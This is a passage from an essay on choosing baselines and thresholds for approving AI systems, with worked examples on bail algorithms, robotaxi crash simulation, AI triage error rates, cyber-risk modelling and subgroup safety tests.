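*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) partly solves this problem by using differences between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases more or less at random. A strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, of whom 12 fail to return. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100, of whom 20 fail to return. An algorithm then picks the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, and the researchers count them as jailed. If only 8 of the remaining 70 failed to return, the algorithm has done better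 than the strict judge at the same release rate. The researchers don't have to guess any of these outcomes, because the lenient judge actually released all 90 defendants.

This works only if the two judges see similar defendants. The researchers can estimate what would happen if a lenient judge jailed more people, but not what would happen if a court released people whom every judge jails.

Kleinberg and colleagues applied the method to New York City, using data on more than 750,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They estimated that an algorithm could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. These figures depend partly on estimated outcomes for jailed defendants, so they are less reliable than the comparison between judges. They are also based on a court that follows the algorithm's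 ranking, which real judges can ignore.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues studied what judges do with such advice, using an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether the judge saw a risk score for each case. Randomization doesn't solve the selective labels problem by itself, because the outcomes of people the judge detains are still missing, but it does allow the results for one group of cases to be subtracted from the results for the other.

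In a simplified version, each group has 1,000 defendants:

| | Judge alone | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released and failed to return | 100 | 90 |
| Released and returned | 600 | 630 |
| Jailed, though they would have returned | *N* − 600 | *N* − 630 |

Here *N* is the number of defendants in each group who would return if released. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. The advice therefore led to 30 fewer needless jailings as well as 10 fewer failures to return. The calculation assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

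In the real experiment, where the judge decided whether to require cash bail, the risk score did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. The researchers also found that replacing the judge with the score or with a language model would make decisions worse. For the algorithms alone, they could calculate only a range of possible error rates, because an algorithm would release some people the judge had held.

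The two studies are compatible, because an algorithm can rank defendants better than judges do in New York while a simpler score fails to help a judge in Wisconsin. The Wisconsin design is more useful for an approval decision because it tests the combination of person and machine that a court would use.

### Replaying crashes with a different driver

Simulation constructs the outcome that was not observed. For example, in its comparison with NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver, Waymo replayed reconstructed crashes with a different driver.

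Waymo also cites an earlier study of fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona. The company's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The lower figure in the NIEON comparison comes from a different set of crashes. The perfect score is less informative than the 82% because many fatal crashes begin with someone speeding or running a red light, and almost any law-abiding driver would avoid starting those.

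Replays of human crashes also can't reveal the new crashes that the software would cause. Suppose the software avoids 90 of 100 human crashes but causes 30 others, perhaps by stopping where nobody expects it. The replays will show a 90% reduction when the true reduction is 60%.

The simulator also has to model how other road users would react to the new driver. If the car behind repeats its recorded movements exactly, it may hit a robotaxi that has slowed down, even though a real driver would have braked. If the simulated drivers are too alert, the simulation will miss crashes that would have happened on the road.

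Engineers can check parts of the simulation. A reconstruction with the original driver's behaviour should reproduce the original crash, and a real car on a test track should brake and steer as its simulated version does. In the Chandler study, nearly all the crashes that the software could not change in simulation were ones in which another vehicle hit the software-driven car from behind. On the road, Waymo's injury record also shows the least improvement over the human benchmark in front-to-rear crashes. That agreement supports the simulation's results on which kinds of crash remain, though it doesn't confirm the percentages. A stricter test would be for a company to publish a predicted crash rate before it entered a new city, so that others could compare it with the actual rate.

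### Introducing a system in stages

A health service that can't run a trial may still be able to control where and when a system starts. Suppose a northern region adopts an AI triage service and serious errors fall from 20 to 15 per 10,000 cases. In a southern region without the service, they fall from 18 to 16 over the same period. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the southern change from the northern one:

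(15 − 20) − (16 − 18) = −3

The service would have appeared to prevent 5 errors per 10,000 in a simple before-and-after comparison. The regions can start with different error rates, but the method assumes that those rates would have changed by the same amount without the service. Researchers usually check whether the rates moved together in earlier years. This helps, but it can't rule out a new change in one region, such as the north hiring more nurses in the month the AI arrived.

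The ride-hailing study by Barrios and colleagues extended this method to many cities with different starting dates, but Uber and Lyft chose the order. A regulator can draw the order at random instead. Health officials in the Gambia did so with the hepatitis B vaccine in the 1980s, introducing it in one area after another over about four years. Every area eventually got the vaccine, and the areas still waiting served as controls.

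Staggered starts can also bias the estimate when a system keeps changing. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that the standard calculation uses areas that already have the system as controls for areas that have just received it. If software updates keep making the service safer in the early areas, the calculation subtracts that improvement as if it were a background trend, and so underestimates the system's benefit. If the updates make the service more dangerous, it looks safer than it is. Newer methods avoid this by comparing each area only with areas that don't have the system yet.

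Once every area has the system, no areas are left to serve as controls. A company can instead keep a small random share of users, the hold-out group, on the old process. This is easy to do with software and can reveal harms that take a year to appear. The drawback is that once the new system is clearly better, the company must either keep withholding it from some people or end the comparison.

### When a deployment affects people outside it

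All of these designs rely on the system not affecting the control group. Suppose the triage service sends many more people with minor complaints to hospital. Waiting times rise, and serious errors among the hold-out patients go up from 20 to 23 per 10,000. Errors among the service's own users stay at 20, because its better advice offsets the longer waits. The service then appears to prevent 3 errors per 10,000, although nobody is safer than before and the hold-out patients are worse off. More harm to the hold-out patients would make this apparent benefit larger.

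Spillovers can also make a benefit look smaller than it is. If the service relieves pressure on the hospital, errors per 10,000 people might fall from 20 to 15 among users and to 18 in the hold-out group. Comparing the two groups would give a reduction of 3, but the service would have prevented 5 errors per 10,000 users and 2 per 10,000 among everyone else.

Bruno Crépon and colleagues measured a spillover of this kind in a French programme that helped young graduates find work. In 235 local labour markets, they randomly varied the share of eligible job seekers who were offered help, from none to all. Those who got help found stable jobs more often than those in the same area who didn't, but part of the gain came at the expense of the others, who were competing for the same jobs. The researchers could detect this only because their study included areas where nobody received help.

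Robotaxi regulators could copy the design by randomly varying fleet sizes across cities and counting all crashes, including those between two human drivers. The design is much harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model that anyone can use online from the day of its release. Keeping the model from a random 5% of users would reveal little about cyberattacks, because the victims may never have used it.

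### Estimating attacks that have not happened

For a new kind of attack, there may be no records to match or crashes to replay. The remaining option then is to ask experts, preferably in a way that shows where they could be wrong.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* breaks an attack into factors and first estimates each one for a world in which attackers don't use language models. Only then do the experts estimate how a model would change it. In an invented example, 20 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage:

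20 × 10 × 0.05 × $1 million = $10 million a year

Suppose a model raises the number of groups to 25, the attempts to 14, the success rate to 7% and the damage to $1.1 million. Annual damage then nearly triples to about $27 million, even though no factor rises by more than 40%.

The baseline figures come from incident reports, case studies and historical rates where these exist. Experts then estimate how a model changes these figures. They look at a task from a standard test of AI models and estimate how often attackers would succeed at a given step if they had a model that could reliably do that task but nothing harder. The experts answer alone, discuss their disagreements and answer again. A computer then draws thousands of values from the ranges they gave to show how uncertain the total is.

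The researchers tested whether a reviewer would notice bad baseline estimates. They falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasoning behind those three, and gave all twelve to a cybersecurity expert to review.

| Step in a ransomware attack | Researchers' estimate | Falsified estimate | Expert's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | "Probably a little high"; suggested 60% |
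| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | Also "a little high" |
| Collecting valuable files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a serious obstacle |

The expert objected to all three, and the researchers concluded that the process works, at least for cybersecurity. That conclusion is too strong for a test of one person who knew that some values might be false. Two of his objections were mild, and the researchers don't report what he thought of the nine genuine estimates, so he may have found some of those a little high as well. The test shows only that his opinion was closer to the researchers' original figures than to the false ones. If he and the researchers share a mistaken belief about how attacks work, the test won't reveal it.

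Errors of this size matter because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together. The first two falsified figures would together have more than doubled the estimated chance of success (0.85 × 0.90 is about 0.77, while 0.50 × 0.70 is 0.35). An inflated baseline, such as the false 90%, can also remove a step from the search for added risk, because the researchers generally don't estimate how much AI helps with a step whose baseline is above 85%, where there is little room for improvement.

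Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For seven of them, they estimated that the best AI models of the time increased the total risk. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. This is wise because nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one kind of attack, and language models playing the part of experts supplied the rest. For the attack that both assessed, the language models predicted less total risk than the humans did, and with more confidence. The gap between their predictions widened as the assumed AI capabilities grew. A developer who relied on such simulated experts could therefore underestimate the added risk most for the most capable models.

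Expert estimates are still better than an unexplained assertion that an AI model adds little risk, because a critic can dispute a particular step and see how much the total changes. Events can also contradict them. If experts using a risk model predict ten times as much damage from cyberattacks and recorded losses barely change, they have good reason to revise the risk model. In practice the comparison is harder to interpret, because defenders adopt AI too, and nobody can observe how much damage there would have been if neither side had it.

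## Should an approval rule use more than one baseline?

A regulator may want to compare a new system with several baselines, because any estimate of the counterfactual may be wrong. Whether this helps depends on how the regulator combines the results.

### Four rules for the triage model

The triage model's error rate has an upper confidence bound of 16 per 10,000. With a 10% margin, the limit is 22 against clinicians, 16.5 against the previous model, 15.4 against no deployment and 11 against best available practice. Suppose the regulator could also set an absolute ceiling of 18.

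| Rule | Limit per 10,000 | Verdict on the model (upper bound 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass against any of the four baselines | 22 | Pass |
| Pass against all four | 11 | Fail |
| Pass against clinicians and stay below the ceiling | 18 | Pass |
| Pass against the previous model and a fixed anchor (the original 15) | 16.5 | Pass |

All four baselines set limits on the same error rate, so only the weakest affects the verdict under the "any" rule, and only the strictest does under the "all" rule. An extra test is useful only if it measures something different, such as total risk, drift over several generations or harm to a particular group. Britain's two tests for automated vehicles meet this condition, since one concerns how well the vehicles drive and the other whether the roads become safer.

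The cost of a wrong decision depends on what patients would otherwise have done. Let *c* be the share who would have seen a clinician, with 20 errors per 10,000, while the rest would have done nothing, with 10. Approving the model then changes the number of errors per 10,000 by:

15 − (20*c* + 10(1 − *c*)) = 5 − 10*c*

If every patient would otherwise have seen a clinician, the model prevents 5 serious errors per 10,000 cases. A regulator that requires the model to pass against all four baselines would reject it, which would lead to 500 more serious errors a year in a service with a million cases. If every patient would otherwise have done nothing, the model adds 5 serious errors per 10,000 cases, but the "any" rule still approves it because it passes against at least one baseline. The added and prevented errors cancel out when half the patients would have seen a clinician and half would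 have done nothing.

The "any" rule also allows faster drift than a comparison with the previous model alone. The next model can make 22 errors, because it only has to pass against clinicians, and each later model can make 10% more errors than its predecessor. The fifth model can therefore make 32 errors (22 × 1.1⁴). Reaching that level takes eight generations when the previous model is the only baseline.

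A fixed anchor stops this drift, but if the rule also uses the previous model as a baseline, a supplier that releases a model with 5 errors per 10,000 has to keep the next one below 5.5. The supplier may therefore hold back its safest model if it plans to release a cheaper one later. The rule based on clinicians and a ceiling avoids this problem but lets the error rate rise from 5 back to 18.

European railways have an "any" rule. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), the company chooses among codes of practice, a reference system and an explicit risk estimate, and the assessor may not impose one of them. Road vehicle engineers have a similar choice. The standard ISO 21448 lists several grounds for accepting a risk, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), and each needs its own benchmark.

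The railway rule is stricter than the "any" rule for triage because each method has its own conditions (a reference system, for example, must still qualify for approval). The regulation also makes it harder to avoid a full risk assessment by splitting a large change into small ones. When a company decides whether a change is significant enough to need one, it must count all recent safety-related changes that it judged insignificant. This is a sensible protection against drift, although the company itself decides what is significant.

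### Minimum endogenous mortality

A ceiling limits the total risk without reference to any existing service. One way to set it is the principle of minimum endogenous mortality, which Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries*, describe as mainly a German practice on the railways. Endogenous mortality is the death rate from natural causes such as illness. In well-developed countries it is lowest between the ages of 5 and 15, at about 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. The principle assumes that each person lives with 20 technical systems at once, and allows each system to add at most 5% to this minimum:

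0.0002 × 0.05 = 0.00001

The ceiling is therefore one death per 100,000 people a year, or about one per billion hours of a person's life.

The railway standard relies on death rates from the 1980s. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) uses more recent German figures and puts the limit at about 2.5 deaths per million people a year, a quarter of the old level. For a system that affects 80 million people, the limit falls from 800 deaths a year to 200 only because children have become healthier.

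The weak point is the assumption of 20 systems. Someone who lives with 40 systems, all at the limit, bears twice the intended risk. A hospital could also count its ten AI tools as one system or as ten, each with its own allowance. Koessler and colleagues point out that a threshold should be stricter when it covers fewer of the ways harm can happen. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They now set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same in total but doesn't depend on how anyone divides the risk.

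Ceilings also vary widely between industries and countries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. So a regulator who adopts a ceiling because the choice of baseline seems arbitrary will face a choice at least as arbitrary.

Some numerical limits mark the level of risk below which no further reduction is required, rather than the level above which a system must be refused. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) explains that under European rail law, a company need not further reduce the risk from a technical failure that could directly cause a catastrophe if the failure happens at most once per billion operating hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses both kinds of limit. Its figures for the public match those of the nuclear industry, and for workers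 it treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 as intolerable. Between the upper and lower limits, employers must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Koessler and colleagues propose that risk thresholds for frontier AI should inform decisions rather than determine them. If a model exceeded a threshold, its developer might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further evaluations. They also warn that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. One remedy is to ask separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it, so that no assessor can easily steer the overall estimate. Using thresholds only to inform decisions is reasonable while estimates are poor, but it cannot stop a company determined to go ahead. The proposal would be much stronger if it included a regulator's veto,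 another option they mention.

### When the ceiling and the comparison disagree

Suppose one in 100 serious triage errors is fatal and the average person uses the service once every two years. The model then causes this many deaths per person each year:

0.0015 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0000075

That is 7.5 per million, below the old mortality ceiling of 10 but three times the updated one of 2.5. Clinicians, at 10 per million, exceed the updated ceiling by even more, and best available practice, at 5, also exceeds it. If the regulator rejects the model because of the ceiling and patients go back to clinicians, more patients will die.

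The comparison should prevail over the ceiling when refusing a deployment would leave the same people at greater risk of the same harm. If refusal would remove the risk, the ceiling should prevail. For example, if a robotaxi service mostly creates trips that nobody would otherwise have made, its passengers and the people around them can avoid the danger by going without the service.

In a paper that covers railway engineering, Sykora and colleagues describe a principle that seems to favour the ceiling. If a worker or member of the public faces an excessive risk, the operator must adopt safety measures whether or not they are cost-effective. But those measures need not include closing the service. A regulator could approve the triage model because it is safer than clinicians and also require the health service to pay for improvements until the risk is below the ceiling.

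Even required safety improvements can increase total deaths. After several fatal train crashes in Britain, an inquiry recommended a timetable for installing better train protection. In 2002 a rail industry report argued that keeping to the timetable would lead to more deaths, because passengers would move to the roads. The industry had an interest in a slower timetable, but its argument was legitimate, and a ceiling on rail deaths alone would not have counted the added deaths on the roads.

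The model can also meet the ceiling but fail the comparison with clinicians. If clinicians improved to 8 errors per 10,000, the model's 15 would still be below the ceiling of 18. Meeting the ceiling wouldn't justify 7 more errors, so the decision should follow the comparison here too, unless the model has some other large benefit.

Junietz and colleagues instead add the two kinds of test together. People who drive 4,000 km a year on German motorways have a risk of about 6.1 deaths per million drivers. For users of automated cars, the researchers add the mortality ceiling of 2.5, which gives a total limit of 8.6. The ceiling in effect becomes a margin of 41% above the existing risk. They justify it by arguing that users choose the technology and benefit from it. That may be fair to an informed customer, but a limit above the existing risk should not be described as "no less safe".

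### An average can hide a group that is worse off

Suppose the triage model makes 13 errors per 10,000 among the 90% of patients who are fluent in its language and 33 among the other 10%. Its average is the familiar 15:

0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 33 = 15

If clinicians make 20 errors per 10,000 in both groups, the model makes 25% fewer errors than they do on average, but 65% more for the less fluent patients.

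A deployment can reduce total harm while increasing harm to one group, which Koopman and Widen (2024) call risk transfer in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. They cite a European Commission ethics report which recommends that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. They also quote Noah Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which "may not be acceptable" despite the net 900 lives saved. Existing rules often leave such cases open. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that a UN regulation and an EU regulation on automated driving both use human performance as the baseline, but that how to address concerns beyond net accident statistics remains unclear.

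Taken literally, a rule of "no more harm to any group" sets a margin of zero, and even an equally safe system would almost always fail it. A workable version is subgroup non-inferiority, in which the supplier must pass a separate test for each group, with a margin set for that group.

Such tests need a lot of data. If the model makes 15 errors per 10,000 cases in every group and clinicians make 20, the earlier calculation gives about 75,000 cases per arm for one test. For a group that makes up 10% of patients, a trial that recruits in proportion needs 750,000 per arm. If the model is only as good as clinicians in that group, the trial needs 10.5 million per arm. Recruiting more heavily from the group reduces the total, if there are enough such patients.

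Each additional test also makes it more likely that a good system will fail one by chance. With ten independent groups and a 90% chance of passing each test, the chance of passing all ten is 35% (0.9¹⁰). Raising that to 90% takes about 1.7 times as many cases in every group. The rule still protects patients well, because a system that is too dangerous for even one group has at most a 2.5% chance of passing that group's test.

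A regulator could make this feasible by requiring proof only for a few groups that have a plausible reason to fare worse, and monitoring the rest after approval. Widening the margin to 30% would also help. A system as good as clinicians would then need about 117,000 cases per arm from the group instead of 1.05 million, and one that made 65% more errors would still be very likely to fail. But the regulator might approve a system that makes up to 30% more errors for that group.

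Another approach is to limit each group's absolute risk. Knochenhauer and colleagues give examples from Norwegian offshore oil, where operators have used limits of 10 deaths per 100 million working hours for the average worker and 25 for specially exposed groups. For the most exposed person outside the workforce, they have used a limit of one in 100,000 a year. These limits prevent a low average risk from hiding a very high risk to some people, though they don't make the risks equal.

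Separate limits matter most when the people who bear a new risk don't share the benefits. A motorway driver may accept some danger in return for reading on the way to work, but a motorcyclist in the next lane gets nothing in return. Junietz and colleagues therefore allow automated cars to add only 0.25 deaths per million passers-by a year, a tenth of the limit for users. Passers-by meet more of these cars as the fleet grows, so each car has to become safer to stay within the limit. They calculate that this limit becomes stricter than the one for users once Germany has about 1.6 million automated cars. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving in Urban Environments* divides other road users further, by how they take part in traffic.

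### Who chooses the baseline, and when?

A supplier that sees the upper bound of 16 before naming a baseline can choose clinicians as the baseline and claim success. Koessler and colleagues argue for setting thresholds in advance because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. Where AI adds to an existing danger, they would estimate the baseline first, then set the threshold, and then estimate how much the AI adds. The risk-management standards that Ziosi and colleagues review also place the choice of criteria in the planning stage, before risk analysis. For the triage model, the regulator would record the baseline, harm, unit, margin and groups before the trial begins.

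Choosing the baseline in advance doesn't help much if the supplier picks an easy one. On European railways, an independent assessor checks the company's work, but the company chooses the method. The company may also appoint the assessor if the law has not designated one, and may overrule parts of the assessor's report if it documents why. Norwegian oil operators write their own risk criteria. Van Veen warns that when organisations set their own values, one may reject a risk that another would only consider reducing.

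Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set thresholds. That seems right, though official numbers can also come from bargaining. When the German and French railways calculated safety targets for a shared European train control system, they got different results. According to Knochenhauer and colleagues, the target they eventually accepted, two dangerous failures per billion hours, came from negotiation. It was stricter than the German calculation, so the bargaining did not produce the weakest option.

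The supplier can publish results against several other baselines, whoever chooses the one used for approval. The extra comparisons can reveal what Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. Suppose the average car has a risk of 100, a new car with automatic emergency braking has a risk of 80 with a human driver, and the same car has a risk of 90 when it drives itself. The automated car is 10% safer than the average car but 12.5% more dangerous than the same car with a human driver. Anyone who sees only the first comparison will credit the automation with a benefit that comes from the emergency braking.

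### Expiry dates and moving baselines

If better tools help clinicians cut their errors from 20 to 12 per 10,000, the limit based on their error rate falls from 22 to 13.2, and the triage model no longer passes. The supplier has no reason to mention this, but an expiry date on the approval means someone has to check whether the model still meets the limit.

The incumbent process may disappear after AI replaces it. After a few years of AI triage, too few clinicians may still be doing the job for anyone to measure their error rate. The regulator could keep the last measured rate as a fixed baseline, or require the health service to keep a small clinician-run service going. The clinician-run service costs more, but it provides a current comparison and gives patients somewhere to go if the regulator withdraws the model.

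A regulator can also announce in advance how the limit will tighten. Junietz and colleagues suggest that when automated cars first appear, the overall rate of fatal motorway accidents should be allowed to rise one standard deviation above its existing trend, or about 23 fatal accidents a year in Germany. Once all cars are automated, the rate would have to be three standard deviations below the trend. The trend has to be a projection, because nobody can observe how many fatal accidents human drivers would have had on roads they no longer use.

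How often to re-test depends on how quickly things change. Some countries update the risk assessments of their nuclear plants every year and others only every ten years. Ten years would be far too long for AI models that developers replace within months. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes reviewing the reporting requirements for AI developers' internal systems at least once a year, with an emergency procedure for new kinds of risk. Approvals could similarly have a fixed expiry date, with an earlier re-test if the incumbent process improves sharply or ends. The EU code already has one such trigger, which applies when a reference model loses its status.

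### Delay and discretion

Each additional test takes time, and people may get hurt in the meantime. For example, according to Airbus data that Junietz and colleagues cite, each new generation of airliners at first had a higher rate of fatal accidents than the aircraft already in service, but had the lowest rate after five to ten years. A rule requiring each generation to match the last from its first day, had it been enforceable, might have grounded the aircraft that later became the safest.

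Junietz and colleagues conclude that regulators should accept some uncertainty, limit the number of vehicles at first and monitor them closely. This approach worked in aviation partly because airlines introduce new aircraft slowly and investigators study every serious accident. The aviation precedent is weaker support for releasing an AI model to millions of people in a day.

Restricting an approval can avoid much of the delay. Suppose the triage service has a million cases a year, and early data suggest that the model does badly with less fluent patients. Approving it for everyone would spare 500 errors a year overall, so a six-month wait for a larger trial would forgo 250. But if the regulator approves it at once for fluent patients only, and the others keep seeing clinicians, it spares 630 a year:

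900,000 × 7 / 10,000 = 630

More tests also give officials more grounds for refusing a system they dislike or approving one they favour. European rail law limits this discretion by barring national authorities from requesting additional checks unless they can show a substantial safety risk. This makes decisions predictable, but an official who suspects that a system harms an untested group may need the additional check to show that the risk exists.

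Mehta borrows a compromise called "guided discretion" from banking, where regulators have to address a standard public indicator when they make a decision but keep the final say. An approval rule could similarly set a default baseline and let officials depart from it if they publish their reasons. Under such a rule, the US trucking regulator would have had to say whether its baseline had changed between refusing the beacons in 2024 and allowing them in 2026.
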